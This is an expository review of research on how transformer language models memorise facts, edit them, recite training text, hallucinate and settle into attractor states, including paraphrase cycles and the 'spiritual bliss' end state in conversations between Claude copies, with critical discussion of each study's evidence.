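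- The attention heads find the subject and the relation, and their value and output matrices recall every answer stored under each. "France" recalls everything about France and "capital" recalls all capitals. Only Paris is in both sets, so it gets the highest score.
- Attention passes the sum of the two vectors to the feed-forward layer, whose nonlinear function allows a separate answer for every combination.

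Either solution can store a number of facts roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses, if attention is large enough to pick out the subjects and relations. In experiments with models of many shapes, the number of facts stored at 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. Models with fewer attention parameters could store as many facts if they had more feed-forward parameters.

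No method of storage could do much better. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, there are 10,000 facts, and each takes 3 bits to specify. Any model that answers perfectly must therefore store at least about 30,000 bits.

When there are many more subjects than relations, the theory also predicts an intermediate stage in training. The model first learns which answers fit the relation and ignores the subject, so it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. Nichani and colleagues call this hallucination. They proved that this stage occurs with a simplified form of attention and also observed it with ordinary softmax attention. Whether large language models store facts in similar ways is still an open question.

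### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In a real model, interpretability researchers have looked for facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, which compute

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}^{T} x)$$

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) describes two ways to read a feed-forward layer as a memory. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that each hidden unit holds one key, its column in $W_{\text{up}}$, and one value, its column in $W_{\text{down}}$. When the key matches the input, the layer adds the value to the residual stream. Kevin Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole hidden vector $f(W_{\text{up}}^{T}x)$ as the key. On this reading, $W_{\text{down}}$ works like the matrix in the France example, and a small change to it should be enough to replace a fact. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu et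 al., 2025) also treats feed-forward layers as associative memories, and measures retrieval by a signal-to-noise ratio.

Meng's team built an editing method, ROME, on the second reading. To make key $k$ return a new value $v$, ROME changes the matrix by

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}$$

The first factor is the difference between the value we want, $v$, and the value the matrix currently returns for $k$. Multiplying the fraction by $k$ gives exactly 1, so the edited matrix returns $v$. The matrix $C$ describes which keys occur in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on them.

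In the France example, we can make the matrix return Rome for France. With $C$ built from the two cues, the edited matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

France now gives (0, 1), which is Rome, and Italy still gives (0.6, 1). A plain outer product without $C$ would have changed Italy's result to (0, 1.24). A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so ROME can keep the disturbance to other facts small but can't remove it.

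ROME now has several successors, and Benz and colleagues' tool offers seven editing methods. Their case studies with ROME in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, show that the model can arrive at an edited fact differently from a learned one. Before editing, the model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a related token first appeared among the ten most likely at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", that token was already the most likely at layer 24.

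Some edits damage the whole model. When Benz and colleagues edited a model to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose 50-fold. Earlier work had traced such collapses to subjects that consist of a single token at the start of the prompt. These subjects make the denominator of the update formula abnormal, so the update is far too large. Edits to longer subjects, or to single-token subjects in the middle of the prompt, did not cause this damage.

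### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Researchers disrupt the subject in the prompt, restore the original activations one at a time, and see which ones bring back the right answer. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that these results barely predict which layer is best to edit, and that an edit can work well in a layer where tracing finds little effect.

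An edit can work without changing the place where the model stored a fact, because it can override the answer anywhere on its way to the output. In the Musk example, causal tracing pointed to layer 7, but editing that layer gave much the same result as editing layer 17.

A defender of localisation can reply that causal tracing may be a poor way to locate facts. Benz and colleagues have some evidence for this. They traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. A storage place shouldn't move when the question is rephrased, though these are only a few hand-picked examples. Either way, a trace is not a reliable basis for choosing where to edit, so researchers have to test the edit itself on rephrased questions, neighbouring facts and unrelated text.

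### Memorising by arrangement

In the outer-product account, an item's embedding is only a label. The vectors for France and Italy could be random, because everything the model knows about them is in $W$. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that models often memorise by arranging the embeddings instead, so that related items lie close together. In the simplest versions of the two accounts, the score of item $v$ as the answer to item $u$ is

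$$\text{associative: } e_u^{T} W e_v \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } e_u\cdot e_v$$

A geometric memory contains more than the training data states directly, because even two items that never occurred together are some distance apart.

To distinguish between the accounts, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The model memorises every link in both directions. It is then given the last node of a path and must name the first node after the centre. It is trained on this task for 75% of the paths, and for the rest it has seen only the individual links.

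An associative memory would have to look up the node before the given one, then the node before that, and so on, up to ten times without outputting the intermediate nodes. This is very hard to learn from the final answer alone, because a model that gets nine of ten lookups right receives no more credit than one that gets none. A geometric memory makes the task easy. If all nodes on a path have similar vectors, the answer is the neighbour of the centre most similar to the given node.

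Transformers learned the task on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with up to 100% accuracy on the unseen paths. The chance of guessing correctly is one divided by the number of paths. The first and last nodes of the same path had similar embeddings. Models failed when their embeddings were frozen at random values, which prevented training from arranging them.

It is unclear why models learn this arrangement instead of a lookup table. The arrangement appears even when training covers only single links, so the path task doesn't cause it. Small models can store the same links with frozen embeddings, so they have room for a lookup table. The lookup table is also quicker to learn, taking 2 training steps on a small graph where the arrangement took about 100. For sparse graphs, its description is at most about twice as long as the arrangement's.

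Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain this using a simpler two-layer model, where training favours the top eigenvectors of the graph. These eigenvectors carry long-range information. For example, if two patterns of links have eigenvalues of 2 and 1, the first counts twice as much as the second over one step but 1,024 times as much over ten.

The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and the team accepts that the associative account is sufficient for unrelated facts. It suspects that transformers combine both kinds of memory. The team expects facts stored as an arrangement to be harder to edit, because moving one item changes its relation to all the others, whereas a change to one entry in a lookup table can be local. It cites an earlier study that ran into such problems with facts arranged in a cycle.

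### Text memorised word for word

Language models can also recite long passages of their training text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) conclude that such passages are hard to locate and probably spread over many weights. They therefore tried to separate recitation from general ability by the curvature of the loss landscape, or how sharply the prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

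Earlier work linked memorised examples to high curvature, but curvature averaged over many examples is lower along directions specific to one memorised example than along directions that many examples share. Suppose each of 100 passages depends on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and 0 for the others. The average curvature along each of these directions is 0.5. A direction that all 100 passages use, with a curvature of only 5 for each, has an average of 5. Directions that are flat on average should therefore contain much of what the model uses for reciting.

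Computing exact curvature takes too much computation for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it. For each weight matrix, they collect the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output, and compute the eigenvectors of both sets. The outer product of a gradient eigenvector and an activation eigenvector is one component of the matrix, and its curvature is roughly the product of the two eigenvalues. They then remove the components with the lowest curvature.

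In OLMo-2 7B, they edited three of the 32 layers and kept 60% of the total curvature. They compared the result with Balanced Subnet, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to remove, and with SVD truncation, which removes the weakest singular directions of a matrix without using curvature:

| Method | Web passages recited exactly | Famous quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
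|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The quotations were not used to prepare the edits, so they can be used to test how well each method generalises to other memorised text. Removing flat components worked much better on them than Balanced Subnet. But SVD truncation did almost as well, so using curvature adds little at this model size. The gap between these two methods was larger in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 28% of the quotations remained after the curvature edit and 40% after truncation.

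The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. The model scored 95% to 106% of its original result on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74% to 86% on facts from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among facts from memory, accuracy fell most on the rare kinds. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

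Merullo and colleagues also related these losses to a measurement on the unedited model. The more strongly a task's activations interacted with the flat components relative to the curved ones, the more the edit tended to harm performance on that task. This is probably the most useful result for interpretability researchers because it helps predict which tasks an edit will damage. It doesn't explain why arithmetic uses the flat components. The model may have memorised individual sums, or arithmetic may need precise directions that few other tasks use. The removed text may also return after further training.

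Curvature over the inputs has a similar use in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a model begins to memorise around the point in training where the curvature for its training images separates from the curvature for new images. The measure works for the model as a whole, but it can't be used to predict how often the model will copy a particular image.

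### Basins without an energy function

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis by Bao Pham, argues that learning to predict can also create real basins. Pham calls any system that forms basins around data an associative memory, whether or not it has an energy function.

The argument starts from a network like Hopfield's. In the four-unit example, each unit of the stored pattern receives an input of 3 in favour of its present value. If one other unit is wrong, the input falls to 1 and the unit keeps its value. If two are wrong, it falls to −1 and the unit flips. Stronger inputs, relative to the weights, therefore mean a larger basin. Now train each unit to predict its value from the others. The weight from unit $m$ to unit $l$ changes in proportion to the average over all stored patterns of

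$$x_l\, x_m\,\big(1 - \tanh M_l\big)$$

where $x_l$ and $x_m$ are the values of the two units in the pattern and $M_l$ is the strength of the input in favour of the right value. The product $x_l x_m$ is Hopfield's outer product again. The factor in brackets is 1 when $M_l$ is 0 and only 0.005 when it is 3, so training concentrates on the units that are easiest to flip. Nothing forces the weights to be symmetric, so there need not be an energy function.

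Pham tested the idea on language diffusion models. These start from random tokens and revise the whole text repeatedly, using the same network each time, so they come much closer than an ordinary transformer to applying one rule repeatedly. Pham trained 162 such models, with 24 to 384 million parameters, on between 0.01% and 100% of a collection of sentences. To test each model, Pham replaced some tokens of a sentence at random, ran the model, and counted how many of the original tokens returned.

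With little training data, the models restored their training sentences perfectly and failed on new ones. As the data grew, the recovery rate fell for training sentences and rose for new ones until the two were equal. Larger models needed more data to reach this point. For tokens the models restored correctly, entropy was near zero, meaning that almost all the probability was on one token.

The results for small datasets are good evidence of basins, since the models return to particular sentences from many damaged versions. The results for new sentences are weaker evidence. As Pham points out, a model may restore a missing word because it predicts the word correctly from the rest of the sentence. With sampling noise switched off, an undamaged new sentence stayed the same, but after any damage the model no longer recovered it completely. Pham suggests that the basin is flat and contains several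 equally good wordings, and many of the replacement words fit the sentence. Testing this would require checking whether the different end states mean the same thing. Researchers could also compare the full process with a single prediction step to see how much the repetition contributes.

Image diffusion models go through a similar change, with an intermediate stage that Hopfield networks also have. In a small example, Pham trained models on different numbers of points from a circle. The model trained on two points formed a separate basin around each. The model trained on nine also had attractors that matched none of the points, like the blended states in an overloaded Hopfield network. With 1,000 points, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring. Pham sees the blended states as the first sign that a model can produce something new.

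Pham leaves open whether the argument extends to large language models. Ordinary language models also learn by predicting tokens from other tokens, but they never revise a token once they have written it, so a damaged sentence in the context stays damaged. The recovery test therefore has no direct equivalent for them.

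## Distance to a memory basin as a sign of recall or hallucination

Researchers can check whether an ordinary language model's activation for a question lies close to its activations for facts it knows. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) proposes that every learned fact has its own basin, and that a model hallucinates when it has no basin for the fact in question. If this is right, a large distance to the nearest basin should indicate a hallucination even when the model's output looks certain.

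### Teaching a model 1,600 invented facts

Nobody knows exactly which facts a language model has learned, so Liang and colleagues taught a model new ones. They invented 1,600 entities, named E000000 to E001599, gave each a random five-digit code, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with the code. They froze the original weights and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small additions to chosen weight matrices. An adapter replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has only eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so few numbers need training.

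The team placed adapters in the query and key matrices (which determine where a head attends), in the value matrices (which determine what it passes on), in the feed-forward layers, or in all of these. They trained each version once with a single wording of the question and once with 53 wordings, some of them preceded by irrelevant sentences. Then they tested whether the model could recall trained codes from its weights, and whether it could still read the code of an unfamiliar entity from the context:

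| Adapter placement | One wording: from weights | One wording: from context | 53 wordings: from weights | 53 wordings: from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 100% | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 100% | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

When Liang and colleagues trained the model on one wording of a question, recall dropped to zero once they changed the word order. Training the feed-forward adapter on 53 wordings let the model answer every version, but it could no longer read a code from the context, a failure they call context deafness. In their explanation, feed-forward layers create basins deep enough to override the context, while queries and keys only select among basins.

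There are simpler explanations. Feed-forward matrices are larger, so an adapter of the same rank has more parameters to train there. In the single-wording runs, the feed-forward adapter learned the codes in 8,260 steps, compared with 30,620 for the query-key adapter. The query-key adapter may not have finished learning the 53 wordings. The training data also contained no examples where the model had to read a code from the context, so training did not penalize ignoring the context. The team's measurement doesn't show deeper basins either. The gap between the two highest logits, which they treat as depth, was about 17 after training on 53 wordings and about 21 after training on one. The experiment does show that new facts are easiest to add in the feed-forward layers, which fits the view of these layers as outer-product memories.

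### When memory and context disagree

Liang and colleagues also put a code in the context that contradicted the memorised one. After training on one wording, the model never gave the memorised code. The query-key version copied the code from the context 99.5% of the time. The feed-forward version did so 59% of the time and otherwise gave neither code. In those wrong answers, it typically copied four digits correctly and got the fifth wrong, such as writing 98259 instead of 98255.

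After training on 53 wordings, the model got the first digit of the memorised code right in about 77% of cases, but its accuracy fell to near chance over the next four digits. Output entropy stayed flat, so a monitor that tracks only the model's uncertainty would not have detected the drop.

The team then compared the activations in these conflicts with the model's activations when it followed only its memory (the memory path) or only the context (the context path). With one wording, the activations were slightly closer to the memory path at first, but closer to the context path by the fourth and fifth digits. With 53 wordings, they stayed closer to the memory path at every layer and digit, even though the digits were increasingly wrong. This comparison is relative, so activations closer to the memory path can still be far from both paths.

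### Margin

To measure distance to a basin, the team first computed a centre $m_i$ for each known entity $i$. This is the average last-layer activation over several wordings of the question, taken just before the model writes the first digit. The margin of a new query $x$ with activation $h(x)$ is its distance to the nearest centre:

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

Known entities had margins below 32, while unknown entities, for which the model made up a code, had margins above 104. Any threshold between 32 and 104 would therefore separate the two groups without error. For example, suppose one query lies at distances of 28, 140 and 145 from three centres, and another lies at 125, 131 and 138. Their margins are the distances to the nearest centre, 28 and 125, so a detector that refuses to answer above 60 would answer the first query and refuse the second.

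An entropy threshold can't cleanly separate the made-up codes from the correct answers. About 13% of the made-up codes had almost no entropy, so a threshold low enough to catch every made-up code would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers.

The team ran the same comparison on ordinary knowledge, using the unmodified model. It answered 149 of 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents correctly. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, only 59 of its answers matched an accepted one. The AUROC scores were:

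| Test | Margin | Output entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented codes, 450 queries | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.964 and 0.982 in two experiments |
| Ordinary facts, 196 questions | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.809 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.858 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Context contradicts memory | below 0.75 | below 0.75 | not reported |

In the conflict test, the nearest centre belonged to the right entity in 96% of cases, but only 32% of the answers were correct. The model had evidently identified the entity, and the errors came from the conflict with the context, which a measurement taken before the first digit can't predict.

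### Does margin detect knowledge or membership of a list?

The perfect score on ordinary facts is less impressive than it looks, because the centres came from the 149 questions the model answered correctly. Only correct answers therefore had a centre made from their own question. But a wrong answer would probably also lie close to a centre averaged over rewordings of its own question. A simple control would be to pick 149 of the 196 questions at random, regardless of whether the answers were right, and compute centres for those. If margin separated the chosen questions from the rest just as well, it would be detecting which questions were used to compute the centres.

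Tests with centres from other facts make this worry more serious. With centres only from questions about capitals, margin scored 0.171 on languages, so wrong answers were usually closer to a centre than right ones. It scored 0.528 on continents and 0.476 on TruthfulQA. The detector apparently needs a list of facts the model can recall that includes the fact in question, or at least similar ones, and a user with such a list could look up the answer directly. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a related obstacle. Outlier detectors normally rely on statistics of the training data, which are impractical to estimate for a language model.

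The invented codes are a fairer test because the list of known entities is complete, but the average distances can still be explained without attraction. A query about a known entity was on average 22 from its own centre and about 133 from the next nearest. A query about an unknown entity was also about 133 from its nearest centre. Unknown entities were therefore about as far from known ones as known ones were from each other, as we would expect if each entity simply had its own position.

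A model can also recall facts perfectly without a low margin. The feed-forward adapter trained on one wording recalled all 1,600 codes, yet margin scored 0.434, slightly worse than chance. Only training on varied wordings produced the score of 0.993. Facts in a model's original training data usually occur in many wordings, so margin may work better for them, but a high margin doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact.

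### Are the centres attractors?

Each layer changes an activation $h$ into $h + \Delta(h)$, and Liang and colleagues treat memorised facts as fixed points of the process formed by composing the layers. They say that this description is exact. But the layers are different maps, so a fixed point of the whole process need not be a fixed point of any single layer. If one layer doubles a number and the next subtracts 3, the pair turns 3 into 6 and back into 3, although neither layer leaves 3 unchanged. This fixed point would matter only if the pair ran repeatedly, and a transformer doesn't feed its last-layer activation back into the first layer. The next pass starts from the embedding of a new token.

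Closeness to a centre doesn't show that displaced activations converge on it, either. As indirect evidence of convergence, the team computed Jacobians for the attention and feed-forward parts of the model and split each into a symmetric part and a remainder. By squared size, the symmetric part was 25 times larger in the feed-forward layers, which they interpret as the source of the basins' depth. But the size of the symmetric part doesn't show whether a layer shrinks or enlarges the difference between two activations. Changes of −0.5 and +0.5 in a feed-forward layer's output per unit change in its input contribute equally to the measured size, but when the output is added to the residual stream, the first halves the difference and the second increases it by half.

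A test with noise comes closer to measuring recovery. The team added random noise to the input embeddings while the model wrote each code. The noise in each of the 2,048 entries had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the embedding's length, making the noise vector about 23% as long as the embedding. At this level, the feed-forward version trained on 53 wordings made no errors. It failed in about 6% of trials at twice this noise and in nearly all trials at four times. The version trained on one wording failed in about 4% of trials at the first level and 91% at twice that level.

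Recall therefore still works when disturbances stay within a boundary, and varied training moves that boundary outwards. This is good evidence for something like an activation plateau. But the team measured only the output, so we don't know whether the activations returned to their normal path or stayed displaced without changing the answer.

Queries about unknown entities also fit poorly with the idea that hallucination is the absence of a basin. Of 60 such queries, 31 ended in the basin of a memorised entity as the model wrote its answers, and 29 wandered. The 31 captured queries had lower entropy than the others (0.16 compared with 0.44). When a made-up code matched a memorised one, it belonged to the nearest entity only about 16% of the time. This is evidence against an amended theory in which the model lacks a basin for the right entity and falls into a neighbour's instead, because the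 model should then write the neighbour's code.

In a second count, taken at the first digit, only 9 of 100 unknown entities seemed to be heading for a particular basin, and they were still about 120 from its centre. The count of 31 comes from a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which doesn't preserve distances reliably. Measuring the full-dimensional distance to each centre after the last digit would show how many queries end in a basin. If many do, margin would miss those hallucinations at that point and would have to be measured earlier to catch them.

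### Comparison with probes and other distances

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. Margin beat the trained probes on the invented codes, the ordinary facts and TruthfulQA, but these comparisons favour margin because it had a centre for every correct answer, while the probes had to classify questions outside their training data. It is also hard to fit a probe to 2,048 dimensions with 196 questions.

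A better comparison uses detectors built from capitals alone and tested on languages and continents together. Margin scored 0.849, a small network trained on right and wrong answers scored 0.827, and a network trained to predict the margin scored highest, at 0.887. On TruthfulQA, the network trained on right and wrong answers about capitals scored 0.576 and margin scored 0.476, though neither is far from chance. An ordinary classifier can therefore learn most of the signal that carries over to other kinds of question, and it needs no stored centres once trained.

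Probes do much better with more data. Lee, Seo and Lim (*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, 2026) tested probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets with between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. The models read correct and hallucinated answers supplied by the datasets rather than writing their own. Plain logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. The direction from the average correct activation to the average hallucinated one scored 0.834 alone, and removing it reduced detection to chance.

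This result matters for any detector that assumes one basin for correct answers and one for hallucinations. If their centres are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the squared distances from an activation $h$ differ by

$$\lVert h-\mu_0\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_1\rVert^2 = 2h\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0) + \text{constant}$$

Checking which basin centre is nearer is therefore the same as using a linear probe along the difference between the two averages, the weaker of Lee and colleagues' two detectors. They limit their claims to paired examples, so their results may change when models write their own answers.

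*Hallucination Basins* uses almost exactly this kind of detector, based on the ratio of the two distances. Its theory is nearly the opposite of Liang and colleagues', because it places hallucinations inside a basin, around the activation the model has for uninformative text. It computes its centres from training data and tests them on other examples, which avoids the problem with the 149 questions. The detector's scores vary widely. On one set of short factual questions, it scored about 0.98 for three small models but 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B. On summaries, its scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. On questions that require combining several facts, it reached 1.000 for three models, but after only one to three layers. At such an early stage in the network, it is probably detecting some difference in the texts themselves.

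Outlier detection offers another simple alternative. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the average $\mu$ of normal ones, and gives more weight to directions in which normal activations vary little:

$$(h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that earlier methods of this type did worse than trivial baselines on generated text. They improved the method by measuring each token's distance from tokens in good answers and averaging the distances in each layer. A linear regression combines the averages from all layers with the probability of the answer. This substantially outperformed existing methods on eleven datasets. The method uses one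 centre per layer instead of one per fact, so it works for questions that are not on any list. It is therefore a natural baseline for margin, but Liang and colleagues compare margin only with entropy, other simple signals and trained classifiers.

Location in activation space can also help a detector transfer between tasks. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) trains a detector on one benchmark and tests it on others. The detector combines the changes from layer to layer with the direction of the activations and a coarse region, given by the nearest of a set of learned points. On unseen reasoning benchmarks, it improved the selection of correct answers by up to 21% over linear probes and up to 12% over a detector that used only the layer-to-layer changes. The regions are categories learned for the task, and the method doesn't assume that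 activations settle in them.

Better internal detectors would be useful because entropy seems to become less reliable in larger models. When Qwen2.5 models answered trivia questions incorrectly, their entropy was below 0.1 in 0.3% of cases at 0.5 billion parameters and in 21% at 14 billion. Liang and colleagues expect margin to improve with size, but their evidence comes from a small artificial network. To detect confident errors in real language models, they used linear probes, which scored 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy.

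### Wrong answers that the model has learned

A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together in its training data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination. To identify these errors, they block attention from the subject's tokens and measure how much the prediction changes. If the change is larger than the average for correct answers, they count the error as associated. Otherwise they count it as unassociated, as when a model gives a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

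In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's activation distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but only 0.69 for associated errors. Using the answer's probability instead gave AUROCs of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. In terms of basins, an associated hallucination comes from a basin that contains the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues accept that margin can't detect such errors.

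The activations for unassociated errors were also fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine of about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers. This similarity might reconcile the two basin theories. When a model has learned nothing about a subject, its activation could be far from those of all the facts it has learned and still be close to a default state that such questions share.

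The distinction matters for training models to refuse questions they can't answer correctly. After training on unassociated questions, the model refused 82% of new ones, but after training on questions that produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones. Associated errors are most common for popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about.

### Hallucination as early commitment

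*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* looks for basins across generated tokens instead of across layers. The study sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of these prompts, 27 produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated continuations. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly 3 times, with Naypyidaw, and wrongly 17 times, with answers such as Yangon.

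Comparing runs from the same prompt removes any effect of the prompt's wording. The activations are identical until the model picks its first token. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the predictions of correct and hallucinated runs clearly differed by the next step, which isn't surprising because the runs had processed different tokens by then.

To test whether the activations cause the difference, the study used activation patching, replacing the newest token's activation at one layer with the activation from a run with the opposite outcome. Putting a hallucinated activation into a correct run produced a hallucination in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer. The reverse patch corrected a hallucinated run in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% correct answers when the model ran the prompt again without a patch. Patching four steps in a row raised the correction rate at layer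 20 from 12.5% to 33.3%. The study concludes that a run enters the hallucination basin much more easily than it leaves.

The patching results rest on 8 prompts with three trials each, or 24 trials per condition, and the headline figures come from the best of 28 layers. The results also vary between repetitions. The same patch at layer 20 corrupted 21 of 24 runs in one series and 14 of 24 in another. The study describes the best-layer results as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

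The larger problem is that the study had no control for corruption. Only 10.4% of unpatched runs were correct, so any patch that disrupted a correct run might have produced a wrong answer. Patching activations from unrelated prompts into correct runs would show how much of the 87.5% depends on the hallucinated activation, but the study used this control only for corrections.

It also found that the activation at the end of the prompt predicts how often the model will hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.776. But the correlation was not statistically significant within any of the three prompt categories the paper checked separately. So the activation seems to reflect mainly the type of prompt, such as arithmetic or a question about an invented theorem.

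Because the process runs over tokens, the text a model has already written can keep it on the wrong path. Once a model has written "Yangon", the most likely continuation is about Yangon. The refusal experiment with one steered token had the same problem. The same control, giving the first wrong words to a fresh run without a patch, would help here.

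## Stable end states in long conversations

A model's earlier words influence its output even more when each whole reply becomes its next input. This feedback can make a model alternate between two wordings of the same sentence, or lead two copies of a model to end their conversation in spiritual poetry.

### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

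The team measured this with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each text and the one from two rounds earlier, so it is 1 when the two are always identical. On English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A high score alone doesn't prove that there is a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. Better evidence is that consecutive versions differed more than versions two rounds apart, so the odd rounds formed one group and the even rounds another.

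This is a clear case of a cycle because both the rule and the state are easy to define. Every round uses the same prompt, and the model receives only the latest text, so that text is the whole state. The process can return to an earlier state, which a growing conversation never does. The four-unit network also alternated between two states when all its units updated at once.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model cycles because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is a good paraphrase of B, so returning to A satisfies the instruction to change the wording. Over successive rounds, each text became easier to predict from both the one before it and the one after it. When the team also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the model cycled through three versions instead of two. This fits the explanation, because the oldest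 of the three was then the closest wording that the instruction still allowed.

The team also tried to break the cycle by editing 5% of the text after every round. This lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonym replacements, 0.66 with random insertions or deletions of words, and 0.62 with word swaps. The 0.04 drop for synonyms is no larger than the share of text edited. But the score compares only texts two rounds apart, so it can't show whether the loop returned to its original pair of versions or moved to a new pair. Making a single edit and then letting the loop run undisturbed would answer that.

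Changing the rule didn't stop the cycle either. It persisted when the team picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when four different models took turns. Prompting for more varied grammar weakened it, from 0.80 to 0.67 on longer texts. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the output became nonsense.

Some of this stability comes from the procedure. In each round the team generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycle. Less predictable paraphrases can also be more useful as extra training data. A news classifier reached 83.1% accuracy without paraphrases, 83.8% with the most predictable paraphrases and 84.4% with the least predictable. The comparison leaves out the simpler method of paraphrasing the original text several times, which avoids the loop.

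### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model that began with a prompt as loose as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty space to represent silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

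Anthropic used the 90% figure only for the early shift to philosophy, and wrote "most" for the spiritual phase. Later accounts often apply the figure to the whole progression. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) does this, and a forum post, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, gives about 100%.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the thanks but before the spiritual phase. The state also appeared without the open-ended prompt, arising within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which Claude had a specific task or role.

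Anthropic did not intentionally train the model to do this. One explanation is that the conversation amplifies a small bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares it to games in which an AI repeatedly redraws an image until it becomes a caricature. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, 30 replies would make the conversation about 17 times as effusive. If this explanation is right, a partner who answers plainly should stop the escalation. Another explanation, which Ko and Geiping also discuss, is that without a human user, the model's character falls back on whatever training reinforced most. Both explanations could be true, since training could supply the bias that the conversation amplifies.

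### Later Claude models end differently

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The spiritual state had disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the newer models had end states of their own:

| Model | Most common topic | Typical end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss in 32% of conversations |
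| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji in 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish in 55% |

If these are attractors, new training can replace one with another. Not all language models, or even all Claude models, show the bliss state. Anthropic leaves open whether such differences are personalities or "trained stylistic tendencies".

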